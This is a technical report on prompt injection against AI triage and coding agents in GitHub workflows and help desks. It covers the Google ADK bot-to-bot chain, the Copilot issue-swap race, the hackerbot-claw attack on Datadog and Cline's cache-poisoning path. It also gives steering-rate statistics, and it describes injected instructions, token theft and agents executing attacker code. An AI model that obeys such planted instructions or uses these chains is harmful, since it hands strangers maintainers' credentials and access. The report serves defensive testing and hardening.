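Some projects let maintainers run operations by commenting on an issue or pull request. GitHub Security Lab notes that this practice, known as IssueOps, requires elevated permissions. In one NVIDIA project, a maintainer could comment "/ok to test" on a stranger's pull request, and a bot would copy the code into the project for testing. BoostSecurity's *Split-Second Side Doors* reports that the stranger could change the code after the maintainer commented but before the bot copied it. NVIDIA fixed this by requiring the maintainer to include the identifier of the exact version in the comment.

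Ordinary text can act as a command. BoostSecurity also found a workflow in the Jupyter Notebook project that started when a maintainer wrote "please update snapshots". Depending on how such a workflow matches text, a triage model with a maintainer's account could trigger it just by quoting a ticket in its summary. The Jupyter developers had added a check against late changes to the code, but it read a field that didn't exist, and the workflow continued without the check instead of stopping. When a trace records that a reader performs a check, someone should confirm that the check can block the action.

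Whether these workflows act on a comment typically depends on which account posted it. This can go wrong when a model posts through a trusted account, as Google found with two of its own agents.

### Google's Agent Development Kit

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a toolkit for building AI agents, and its Python version has a public GitHub repository. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report for Pillar Security, describes how a stranger's text could pass through one of that repository's agents and control another.

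The project used an agent to triage pull requests from the public. The agent could read a pull request, add a label and post a comment, but it had no tool for changing code. It posted as adk-bot, an ordinary user account with collaborator status, using that account's personal access token. The project also had an agent based on Google's Gemini model that trusted people could call by starting a comment with its name. A workflow checked the commenter's account status and then passed the comment to the Gemini agent as instructions. Comments from adk-bot passed this check because adk-bot was a collaborator, so anyone who could influence the triage agent's comments could instruct the Gemini agent.

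Another researcher had already shown that a pull request could make the real triage agent post a chosen phrase. Lisichkin tested the rest of the path in a copy of the setup, using his own accounts. His early attempts failed, but he eventually got the triage agent to post a comment that started the Gemini workflow. He then ran commands on the machine handling the job and extracted its token. The token didn't allow code changes, but it allowed him to edit other people's comments, dismiss reviews and submit a review in the name of the project's automation. An attacker could have used it to make a harmful pull request appear to have passed review.

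Within days of this discovery, the project added two more workflows with the same weakness and more at stake. One analysed new issues and posted its analysis as adk-bot. The other had an agent write a fix and open a pull request when an owner, member or collaborator posted a command in a comment. A comment from adk-bot again passed the check. The Hacker News, a security news site, notes that the check verified who posted the command but not whether an outsider had manipulated that account. Lisichkin demonstrated how to use a public issue to run code on the fixing agent's machine and copy adk-bot's token to a server he controlled. The job also held a Google API key and a Google Cloud credential.

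Lisichkin argues that each part was defensible in isolation. A busy public project benefits from automatic triage, and an agent that can only label and comment seems low-risk. Restricting the more powerful agents to trusted accounts is standard practice, and the team had limited the token in the Gemini jobs. However, the checks relied on collaborator status to show that a trusted person had written the comment, and the project had given that status to an account that posted whatever a model wrote after reading strangers' text.

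A trace could have found this from the comment field alone. Some workflows acted on comments from collaborators, and the account column would have shown that the triage agent was a collaborator. In the later pair of workflows, both jobs held the same adk-bot token, so comparing them with each other would have revealed no increase in rights. The increase is obvious when their rights are compared with those of a stranger who has just opened an issue. The choice of credential also mattered, because under GitHub's rule a comment posted with the standard token would not have started another workflow.

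Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. The vulnerable workflows were in production, but Lisichkin demonstrated the Gemini path in a copy. Pillar had not yet answered The Hacker News's questions about where the later demonstration took place. Pillar gave Google a log of injection attempts by other people, but neither account identifies a successful attack by anyone else or a compromised ADK release.

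Pillar's timeline describes the stolen token as broadly scoped, but the report says that public data cannot confirm this, so nobody outside Google can tell whether a thief could have pushed code directly to the main branch. Google told Pillar that the cloud credential gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for AI models, within a project dedicated to managing GitHub. Google did not disclose whether the access went further.

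The fixing agent could open a pull request, but a maintainer had to merge it before the change could reach the toolkit that developers download. Google said the code also went through an internal import and review before it reached the codebase. Google credited Lisichkin and hardened the repository, but declined to pay for the report on the Gemini agent because the attack needed a maintainer to act. That seems a reasonable assessment of the danger to the toolkit's code, but the merge requirement protects the credentials less, because a thief can copy a token out of a running job without a merge.

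Google deleted the issue-analysis and issue-fixing workflows, and a third that analysed pull requests, in a change dated 9 June 2026, four days after Pillar reported the problem with them. According to the accompanying note, Google removed them because they processed untrusted content with broad repository credentials. The Hacker News found none of the three in the main branch on 4 August. For similar projects, Pillar recommends giving bots their own identities, restricting their tokens and tools, and requiring an approval signal that untrusted text cannot produce.

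### Assigning an issue to an agent

At Google, a model posted the command that a maintainer was supposed to give. In an earlier case involving GitHub's Copilot coding agent, a maintainer gave the command, but a stranger could change what it applied to.

GitHub released the Copilot agent as a public preview in May 2025. A maintainer assigns an issue to Copilot from the same menu used to assign it to a colleague. Copilot then treats the issue as its instructions, writes code, adds it to a branch of the project and opens a pull request. Only people with write access can start it, but in a public project almost anyone could have written the issue. By assigning the issue, a maintainer approves its text as instructions, and that approval is only as reliable as the maintainer's knowledge of what the text says.

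Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) showed in *Copilot or Coconspirator* that a maintainer could endorse text they had never seen. A stranger would submit a reasonable request. After reading it, the maintainer only had to assign it to Copilot. The stranger could then replace the text before Copilot read it, a window BoostSecurity puts at about three seconds. Afterward, they could restore the original and delete the record of the change.

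The replacement text could tell Copilot to add a workflow with access to the project's secrets. GitHub required a maintainer's approval for any workflow that Copilot triggered, but the stranger could trigger the new workflow from their own account without approval. This would have given them all the secrets available to the repository and a token with full write access.

Khan distinguishes text that most people wouldn't check from text that nobody could have checked. Training or a clearer display can address careless reading, but neither would have helped here, because even a maintainer who retrieved the raw text through GitHub's API when assigning the issue would have seen only the harmless version. The repair has to ensure that the agent receives the version the maintainer approved.

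Within two days of Khan's report, GitHub stopped outsiders from triggering such workflows. It removed the gap between assignment and reading in July 2025. BoostSecurity had found the same flaw independently. Khan also reported another route, which he was not yet free to describe, and found that it still worked on 2 December 2025.

Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* now states that Copilot receives an issue's title, description and existing comments when the issue is assigned, but not comments added later. GitHub adds in its guide to the agent's risks that Copilot never receives comments from people without write access, and that a person must review and merge its work. The issue's description still reaches Copilot, so the maintainer needs to read all of it before assigning the issue.

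A triage model could remove that reading step. Microsoft explains that programs can also assign issues to Copilot. Suppose a project lets a triage model choose the assignee, includes Copilot among the choices, and applies the result with a maintainer's token. Strangers' text could then reach a code-writing agent with a maintainer's authority, even though no maintainer had read it. In a trace, "Copilot" needs its own row under the assignee field, because assigning an issue to it starts a job that can change code rather than giving a colleague something to read.

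### Readers that are missing from the configuration

A trace based on configuration files can miss some automations that read the model's output. GitHub lets anyone with write access to a project create a Copilot automation, which is a saved prompt that runs on a schedule or in response to an event. GitHub stores these automations separately from the project's files. Its *About Copilot automations* explains that only the creator can see an automation, and even the project's administrators can't. Other people with access can see the sessions it starts, so a reviewer has to look through past sessions and ask colleagues what they have set up.

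The events that can start an automation also change. In June, GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) listed schedules, new issues, and new or updated pull requests, and mentioned that an automation can have a tool for changing labels. By August, a comment containing text chosen by the automation's creator could also start one, according to GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026). A project that traced its triage model's comments in July and found that nothing used them might have found otherwise a month later.

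GitHub limits the danger by offering automations only in private and internal projects, having them ignore events caused by people without write access by default, and letting the creator choose which tools each automation may use. But GitHub acknowledges that one automation's output can trigger another. A project can also turn off the default. Even when it is on, it has the same limitation as Google's check, because a trusted account may be posting text that a stranger influenced.

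The help desk administrator should repeat the trace whenever someone connects a new program, changes the account an existing program uses, or adds a value to a field. Between traces, the audit logs of the provisioning program and the other privileged accounts can reveal unlisted readers, because one that changes access will usually leave a grant or job in those logs that matches no row in the table.

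## Measuring how easily labels can be steered, and what follows

A trace shows the help desk which labels can change access, but not how hard it is for a ticket's author to obtain one. The *steering rate* measures this as the share of attempts in which an attacker gets the triage model to output the value they want.

### Accuracy is a different measurement

The desk probably already measures accuracy by comparing the model's labels on past tickets with the labels a person would have chosen. Like the 2% error rate in the earlier example, that figure applies to tickets whose authors weren't trying to steer the label. A model that mislabels one wording in 500 is 99.8% accurate, but a contractor can keep rewriting a ticket until the model mislabels it.

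The contractor can look for wording that works without submitting test tickets to the desk. Anyone who can roughly guess the triage model's instructions can test tickets on a copy, as Lisichkin did with Google's triage agent, so a limit of ten tickets a day would slow down only attackers who don't prepare this way.

A request that openly asks for the payroll reader role will almost always get that label, so the role field can be perfectly accurate and still have a steering rate near 100%. Tests of prompt injection leave out such requests and usually leave out plausible lies, so they understate how much an author can influence this field.

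### What retries do to a small steering rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At 1% per attempt, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts and a 63% chance within 100.

*When an AI agent came knocking*, written by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper for the monitoring company Datadog, quotes a figure from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document in which Anthropic published the model's test results. An attacker's chance of a successful prompt injection was 21.7% within 100 attempts. Solving the formula for *p* gives about 0.24% per attempt. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts (*n* = 1,000) is about 91%.

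That last step assumes that attempts are independent, and other published figures are evidence against this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for one, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports a test in which Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for two later models. The last column below shows the rate the formula predicts from the first-attempt rate.

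| Model | Success in one attempt | Success within more attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

Every measured figure is lower than the prediction, probably because some test scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Attacks succeed on the easy ones in the first few attempts, leaving only the hard ones. In the extreme case, where attacks always succeed on 22 of 100 scenarios and never on the other 78, the success rate is 22% after one attempt and still 22% after 1,000.

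Estimating from a 100-attempt figure can therefore mislead in both directions. The 63% figure for Opus 4.5 would imply about 1% per attempt, but the first attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. Similarly, 0.24% probably understates how often a first attempt worked against Opus 4.6, and 91% probably overstates how often 1,000 attempts would succeed. An attacker who learns from failures has the opposite effect, because their later attempts are better than their first.

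The help desk's instructions, model and ticket form might make it one of the easy scenarios or one of the hard ones, and you can't tell which from an average over other people's scenarios.

### What the newer system cards add

The Opus 5 figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (24 July 2026). As Schneier on Security quotes it, the most resistant model from another company was Muse Spark, against which attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, ten times the rate for Opus 5. Anthropic published this comparison, in which its own models did best, although the security firm Gray Swan supplied the benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

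Differences this large are a good reason to prefer one model over another, but the desk can't infer its own steering rate from them, partly because results depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, which gave way so often when it operated a graphical interface, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Sorting tickets is different from both jobs. A model may well also resist a request to send private files to a stranger more reliably than an attempt to make it choose "finance" instead of "hardware support", because the wrong label looks harmless.

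Readers also have to check what each percentage measures. In an earlier set of browser tests, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported that 1.4% of all attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the newest safeguards. This is a rate per attack. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for one kind of tool, tested against known attacks. Such a score can't show how quickly the risk grows with retries.

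### The attack on Datadog's triage workflow

On 27 February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked a workflow that does much the same job as the desk's triage model. The account claimed to be an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. According to Hamsen and colleagues, between that day and 2 March it opened 16 pull requests and two issues and posted eight comments, across nine repositories belonging to six organisations.

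Datadog's main public repository uses Claude, through Claude Code Action, to decide which team should handle each new issue. The attacker opened two issues there about 14 minutes apart. In each, the attacker included instructions for the model, trying to dictate all four fields of its answer and also asking for something beyond it.

| What the attacker tried to set | First issue | Second issue |
|---|---|---|
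| Team | A developer-support team | A team named after the attacker |
| Slack channel to notify | A help channel | The same channel |
| Confidence | High | High |
| Explanation, which staff would read in Slack | The attacker's own text | The attacker's own text |
| Labels | A label implying that a review had taken place, on every open issue | No change |
| Code ownership file | No change | A line naming the attacker's team as owner of every file |

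GitHub uses the code ownership file to decide who should review a change, so an attacker who controlled it could perhaps have become the reviewer of their own code. This line would have given the attacker no permissions because the name in it didn't exist. The attacker also knew some of the defensive instructions in the workflow's prompt and told the model to ignore them. Anyone can read a triage prompt in a public repository, and an employee can probably work out much of a private one from the labels it produces.

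Claude identified both issues as manipulation attempts and continued its normal triage. Hamsen and colleagues conclude that the workflow was not vulnerable to prompt injection, but two refusals are weak evidence for that. A model that complied with half of such attempts would still refuse two in a row a quarter of the time.

They write that the damage would have been limited even if the attacker had managed to run code in the triage workflow, because that code could not have reached sensitive secrets, opened pull requests or put code into the repository. Two hours earlier, similar limits had held when the same account successfully attacked another Datadog repository. A workflow there inserted the names of changed files into a script, so a specially chosen file name ran as code. The attacker used this to push a harmless commit to a new branch. Although nobody had foreseen the attack, company-wide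 rules prevented changes to the main branch and release tags, and stopped workflows from approving pull requests.

A successful attack on the triage workflow could still have misrouted an issue, shown staff a stranger's text and labelled every open issue. In a project where a label starts a job, the bulk labelling could have started one job per issue. A credential that could change only the issue under review would have prevented this. Hamsen and colleagues publish a sample workflow that keeps the credential away from the model. A list of valid teams would have blocked the invented team name, but not a real team that was wrong for the issue.

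Both issues included a request for high confidence. The model writes that score after reading the attacker's text, so an attacker who can steer the team label can use the same passage to steer the score. At the help desk, the provisioning program grants a role only when the confidence score is high. This check may catch some honest mistakes, since the model may give confusing tickets a low score, but it gives no protection against someone who controls both the label and the score. A contractor who lies doesn't need to mention confidence, because a clear and detailed false story is easy to classify.

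### Cheap models and better-written attacks

A desk that sorts 1,000 tickets a day has an obvious reason to choose an inexpensive model. According to figures quoted in the same Datadog account, the chance of a successful injection is 40.7% within 100 attempts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58.4% within 10 attempts for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, reports a wider comparison of 27 models. Each model read text containing an instruction to take an unauthorised action, presented as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 low-cost models attempted the action at a mean rate of 0.603, about three times the mean rate of 0.189 for the 15 flagship models.

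Individual models varied widely around the averages. GPT-4o mini, now an old model, attempted the action every time, as did GLM-4.5 Air. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did, but some flagships also had high rates. Mellafe Zuvic grouped the models by cost and suitability for high volumes, without knowing which models companies actually run, and gives no confidence interval for the gap between the two groups. The rates are for attempts inside a sandbox that blocked any real effect, not for successful breaches.

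Mellafe Zuvic also compared two instructions that asked for the same action, one crude and one that fitted the user's task. With the fitted instruction, the success rate rose from 0% to 57% on Gemma 3 12B and from 3% to 46% on Mistral Large. A desk that tried only crude attacks on Gemma would have recorded no successes and wrongly concluded that the model resisted them all.

The effect also differed by language. For Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, the task-fitting version raised the rate from 32% to 52% in English but lowered it from 24% to 4% in Spanish. Mellafe Zuvic warns that the way the test delivered tool calls may account for some of the difference. All of these paired tests used one author's attacks, delivered in one way and in a single turn, so they can't establish the rate for any particular desk. A desk that receives tickets in two languages should test both.

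### Results from working pipelines

The setting also affects the result, as Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) show in *GitInject*. GitInject creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real AI workflow, submits the attack as an outsider would, then checks what changed. When an attack aimed to corrupt a review rather than change the repository, a language model judged the outcome and the researchers checked each verdict. They tested eleven attack scenarios on five workflows from four providers, running each scenario five times. At least one serious attack succeeded against every provider.

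Four of the attacks put text in the body of a pull request or issue. These rarely worked against recent models, and all three Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview resisted all four. The other two attacks put a configuration file in a proposed change. The workflow loaded this file as though the project's owners had written it, even though nobody had accepted the change. Both of these attacks worked against seven of the nine models, and only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both.

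In one comparison, the location of an instruction determined whether it worked. An instruction to reveal a secret key failed in all five runs against each of three Gemini models when it was in the pull request's text, and succeeded in all five when it was in the configuration file. At the help desk, the equivalent of that file might be a knowledge-base article that the triage model reads for routing rules. If contractors can edit the article, a test that uses only ticket text will miss the easier way to steer the model.

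Isbarov and colleagues also ran three established simulators on 69 possible attack channels, 14 of which worked in real pipelines. The best simulator, AgentDojo, missed 10 of the 14, and the other two missed all of them. The simulated machines lacked details such as a credential that GitHub's standard tool had left in a file. The simulators weren't built for this setting, but a desk that tests its model in a notebook, away from the ticketing system, can miss attacks for the same reason.

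In GitInject, five of nine attacks still worked after the model's tools were restricted. Four of those five only aimed to make the reviewer overlook a flaw, which required no tool. Steering a label also targets the model's judgement, so taking tools away from a triage model won't prevent it.

*Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a less obvious way for a customer's words to reach a triage agent. Cypress is a program that tests websites. In Mikhalev's demonstration shop, a customer typed a 407-character note into the delivery field. A test failed because the page didn't shorten the note as it should have, and Cypress quoted the whole note in its error message. A triage agent then read the message to summarise the failed tests.

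The note contained instructions to dismiss the failure as a known problem, leave it out of the summary, send data to an outside address, run two tools, and alert everyone in the chat channel. Mikhalev tried three open models in 55 runs between 8 and 29 November 2026. One model acted on the note in 156 of 165 triages, and the other two in 12 and 9. But those two copied the note into nearly every summary, so a second agent that read the summaries would have received the instructions too.

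The controls around the agent blocked every attempt. The agent held no credentials for the test service, the chat system or the servers, and it could post only once, through a separate notifier. Mikhalev points out that some of the possible harms, such as hiding a failed test, need no network access. The experiment used one note in a demonstration system that its author had built, so the rates won't carry over to other systems. But even at the lowest rate, 9 in 165, a customer who placed ten such orders would have a 43% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

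### How many trials would be enough

Suppose the desk hires a tester who tries 300 times to get the payroll reader label by injection and fails every time. The steering rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test can't rule it out by the usual 95% standard. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at that rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

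The same calculation gives the following limits for other sample sizes.

| Trials without a success | Highest steering rate the test can't rule out | Chance of success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of the middle column. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but attacks could still succeed in about 2.3% of similar scenarios. Isbarov and colleagues similarly warn that no successes in five runs of their own work is still consistent with a success rate of 43.4% per run.

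These limits assume that the trials are independent. Submitting one ticket 300 times reveals little about how the model handles other tickets, so the tester should write many different ones. The limits also apply only to attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker may later think of a better one. The desk would have to repeat the tests whenever its supplier changed the model.

The steering rate is still worth measuring because it helps the desk choose between models, notice when an update has made the model easier to steer, and estimate how many misrouted tickets staff will have to correct. The tester should report the rate for each consequential label separately, since "contractors' queue" may be far easier to obtain than "payroll reader". The tester should also report honest requests, lies and injections separately, and state how many attempts each simulated attacker had.

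A low rate of successful steering can't justify letting the label grant access, because a contractor who fails can try again and needs to succeed only once.

### Testing with the worst output

The desk can avoid the sampling problem by assuming, as Dantuluri and Sundi do, that the attacker controls everything the model outputs. The tester replaces the triage model with a *stub*, a few lines of code that ignore the ticket and return values the tester chooses. If the rest of the system blocks every unauthorised change, whatever the stub returns, the steering rate no longer matters for access.

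This needs a copy of the desk's systems with test accounts and the same rules and permissions as the real ones. The tester then works through these steps.

1. Record who holds each role, who can read each ticket, and which privileged jobs are running.
2. Submit a ticket from the least privileged account that can write one, such as a customer's.
3. Have the stub return the most damaging value that each field permits, for instance the payroll reader role, the contractors' queue, critical urgency and full confidence. In the comment field, use text that any program in the trace would accept as a command, with a harmless effect.
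4. Wait for delayed jobs, including the nightly copy of role members to the reporting tool, and repeat the recording from step 1.
5. Mark each difference that the ticket's author had no permission to cause. Every one is a failure.

Comparing access before and after also catches new ticket readers, whom a search of the logs for permission changes would miss.

The most damaging value is not always obvious because it depends on what was submitted. The contractors' queue is a terrible place for a medical certificate, even though it is right for a broken printer. A tester who is unsure can try all 15,360 combinations of 8 categories, 12 teams, 4 urgency levels, high or low confidence and 20 roles. The stub never calls a language model, so at one second per combination the full set takes a little over four hours. In some runs, the stub should also return an empty answer or a value that isn't on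 the list, to confirm that each check fails closed.

At the invented desk, the test fails on the first run that combines "access request", high confidence and the payroll reader role. It also fails on the medical certificate case and on the case where a customer's urgent ticket gives an engineer administrator rights. It passes a run that only places a ticket in the access-request queue, which any ticket author is allowed to do. These results don't depend on how an attacker would persuade the model, or on whether they would need to.

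A test like this can pass for the wrong reason. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt note that an agent benchmark can show no violations because the agent never attempted an action with an effect. The stub test would also show no unauthorised grants if somebody forgot to connect the provisioning program to the copy. The tester should therefore first confirm that a legitimate grant, such as one the payroll owner has approved, succeeds.

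### Searching every possible output

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt apply the same assumption more systematically in their two evaluators for *Conflux*. The first, SLED, works on a simplified description of a system's principals, permissions, data and possible actions. Whenever the description calls for the language model, SLED tries every output of the right form, whether or not a real model would produce it. It explores the consequences step by step until it finds a violation, exhausts the possibilities or reaches a set limit.

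In one exercise, the researchers gave SLED 20 tasks, 12 of which started more code later. SLED could not clear any of those 12 without following the later code. When it followed that code, it found that seven tasks were safe and detected the unsafe branch the researchers had planted in each of the other five. The help desk's stub test needs to wait for the nightly copy for the same reason.

Exhaustive search soon requires a lot of computation. SLED covered every possibility in five small examples and found no violation. But for a description with only six principals, six actions and nine pieces of data, it generated more than 258 million three-step sequences in its one-hour limit without finishing. It completed the search at that depth for only 3 of the 12 larger descriptions.

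The second evaluator, SLED-V, takes the rules themselves in a format that mathematical solvers can check. For some finite systems, it can establish that a property holds however long the system runs. To guard against empty results, it also deliberately weakens a rule to see whether the property then fails. If no such change makes it fail, the check has shown only that the property follows from how someone wrote the description. The help desk can do the same by switching off its permission check in the test copy and running the stub again. If the test still passes, it isn't testing the check. This would have exposed the Jupyter safeguard that read a nonexistent field.

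Neither evaluator examines the software a company runs. SLED can approve a description that omits an old script, and SLED-V's reference model has just one principal and one action. The stub test covers the running system, including forgotten scripts, but only in the situations the tester sets up. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no finite set of outside observations can rule out later misbehaviour, since two systems could act identically throughout the test and differ afterwards. Finding permissions the company should never have granted takes a separate audit.

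The same paper gives some indication of the errors that imprecise records cause. In 351 symbolic examples, checking only the requester's permission let through all 48 unsafe actions. Checking everyone who might have written the relevant text stopped all 48, but also refused 35 of 208 legitimate tasks. Checking only the people who had actually written it stopped all 48 and refused no legitimate tasks. The examples didn't involve a language model, so the results exclude any failures caused by an agent giving up or misunderstanding.

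### Replaying the same request

The stub shows what the worst output would do. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) used outputs from real models and measured how much of the resulting harm depended on the permissions around them. Comparing two permission systems fairly is hard because a language model may choose a harmful action in one run and a harmless one in the next. The system tested with the harmless action would then look safer.

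Hagverdiyev's solution is *paired replay*. A model read hostile text during an ordinary task and chose an action once. Hagverdiyev saved the resulting request and submitted it unchanged under four permission schemes, resetting the system to the same starting state each time. One scheme used a broad credential that allowed any action. The other three limited the credential to the actions and resources the task needed, and two of them added another security mechanism.

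Five small models were tested on 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, ten times each. They chose an action outside the task's permissions 2,054 times. With the broad credential, 1,649 of those actions took place, and the rest failed for other reasons. None took place under any of the three limited schemes, even though the requests were identical. The limited schemes also allowed all 2,463 tool requests that were within the task's permissions.

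As Hagverdiyev acknowledges, a correctly working limit should produce a result of zero. Hagverdiyev also wrote the correct permissions for each task in advance, which is the hard part in a real organisation. The experiment didn't check whether the models finished their tasks properly. Some models also handled refusals poorly, with Mistral 7B continuing safely in only about 54% of cases. The limits also cannot catch misuse of an action the task allows, such as making the same legitimate payment twice.

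The help desk can use paired replay whenever it changes a rule. It would save a week of triage outputs, add the tester's successful attacks and the stub's worst combinations, and run them all through the old and new versions of the provisioning rules in a test copy. Any difference in who receives access must then come from the rules, and the administrator can inspect each difference before the change goes live.

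## Restricting what the triage model can output and reach

The stub test shows the worst that the help desk's systems would do if an attacker controlled every label. The desk can limit that harm by shortening the lists of values the model may output and by removing its access to any files, tools and credentials it doesn't need to sort tickets. Both changes reduce the number of ways a ticket can cause harm, but neither determines who should have access.

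### A labelling job with one file to read and one to write

Hamsen and colleagues published a sample workflow with their account of the attack on Datadog, and it is a good starting point for such a job. Whenever someone opens or edits a pull request, the workflow labels it as a new feature, a bug fix or documentation, based only on its title. After fetching the repository, the workflow takes four steps.

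1. A script copies the title and the pull request's number into a file. The script handles the title purely as text, so a title can't run as code in the way that a file name did in Datadog's other repository. The prompt doesn't contain the title and only tells the model to read the file. The model still reads the title, though, so an injected instruction can still influence it.
2. The model reads that file and writes a category to a second file. It can't use any other tool or open any other file, which stops it from running commands, changing code or looking for credentials on the machine. It can still write the wrong category.
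3. Ordinary code reads the first line of the second file and compares it with the three permitted values. Anything else stops the job with an error, so an invented label or a paragraph of text goes no further. A wrong category from the list gets through.
4. The last step adds the label, and it is the only step to which the workflow explicitly passes the write token. GitHub's own record of the event supplies the pull request's number, so the model can't label a different one, let alone all of them. The script also puts "kind/" in front of the category, so even a mistake in the list couldn't produce a label such as "safe to test". The step doesn't check whether the category suits the pull request.

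The separation between steps is weaker than it looks, because the whole job has permission to write to pull requests. Isbarov and colleagues found that GitHub's standard tool for fetching code can leave the job's token in a file, and a model that could read any file might find it there. Keeping the token from the model therefore depends on the one-file limit in step 2. The model step also holds the Anthropic key it needs to call Claude. A stricter version would run the model in a separate job with read-only permissions and pass only the category to a second job.

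The author of a pull request can also retry by editing the title, since each edit runs the workflow again. The last step adds labels without removing old ones, so an author who gets three different answers ends up with all three labels. This does little harm in the sample, where nothing responds to the labels. But if another workflow gave documentation changes a lighter review, an author would need to get that label only once. Removing the old category before adding a new one would keep labels from accumulating. Running the job only when someone opens a pull request would prevent retries through title edits, although the author could still open another pull request.

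The sample also covers fewer pull requests than it seems to. GitHub withholds secrets from most strangers' pull requests, so the model step would lack its key for them. Hamsen and colleagues tell projects to strictly avoid `pull_request_target`, the trigger a maintainer might switch to as a workaround. According to *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, a study by the cloud security company Wiz, workflows that start from a new issue do have access to secrets. A project that adapts the sample to sort issues will therefore have strangers' text and a working key in the same job.

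### What a fixed list leaves to the attacker

A choice among eight categories carries at most three bits of information, because 2³ = 8, so whoever controls the category controls at most three yes-or-no choices per ticket. In general, a field with *N* permitted values carries at most log₂ *N* bits. The 15,360 combinations that the tester could try at the invented desk amount to just under 14 bits per ticket.

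Suppose the triage model could read a secret 128-bit key, and an attacker could see which of eight categories it assigned to each ticket. Each category can reveal at most three bits, so leaking the whole key through the category field would take at least 43 tickets. A single free-text comment could contain the whole key. A comment can also contain a link or a false instruction to staff, which a category can't.

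However, the number of bits a field carries is a poor guide to the danger it poses for access. A one-bit field with the values "grant" and "refuse" could open every salary record in the company, while a field with a thousand values that only feeds a monthly chart is harmless. The desk should therefore use the trace to check what each value in each list causes. Deleting "payroll reader" from the list of recommended roles would protect more than deleting a dozen roles that open nothing sensitive.

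Checking a label against a list shows only that the label is well formed. The check would reject "payroll raeder", but it would accept "payroll reader" for a ticket about a broken printer or for the contractor who openly asked for that role.

If an answer is rejected, the desk should send the ticket to a queue that a person reads. Datadog's sample stops with an error, which does little harm because it only leaves a pull request without a label, but a customer's ticket might sit unseen for days. The list of allowed answers should also include a value such as "unclear", because otherwise the model has to force an odd ticket into one of the eight categories. An attacker could aim for either outcome, but would only get a person to look at the ticket, as happened with every ticket before the desk automated anything.

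### Cline's triage job

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool that developers install in their code editors. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude analysed and answered new issues. Khan (adnanthekhan) reports in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue, and that the issue's title went straight into the prompt. The workflow allowed Claude to run shell commands, write and edit files, and fetch web pages.

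The maintainers had restricted the job's GitHub token. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's account of what followed, the job could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't push code. The only secret the workflow gave it directly was an Anthropic key.

The danger came from GitHub's cache, where workflows keep downloaded software so that later runs start faster. Any workflow on the main branch can read and write that branch's cache, even if it never uses caching. Cline's nightly release job, which held the credentials for publishing Cline, loaded software from this cache.

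A stranger's issue could therefore lead to a release. The issue's title would get Claude to run the stranger's code, which would plant altered files in the cache. The nightly job would then run those files with access to the publishing credentials. These credentials were for a nightly test version, but they could also publish the normal version. Cline had recently celebrated five million installations.

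A trace that starts from the triage model's output fields would miss this path, because a cache isn't an output field. Once a model can run commands, the trace has to include every file, cache and service that its machine can write to and that another program reads.

Khan demonstrated the first step in the attack using a copy of the repository and his own Anthropic key. In every attempt, Claude ran the code he had supplied. He described the remaining steps without carrying them out against Cline. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, received no answer to several messages, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflows within 30 minutes.

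Someone else may already have broken in. Khan had noticed that the nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February in ways that suggested a tampered cache. The day after he published, he received an anonymous email from someone claiming to have working credentials. Cline replaced its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. The page staff used to check the change didn't list that token, so it showed no active tokens. On 17 February, somebody used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

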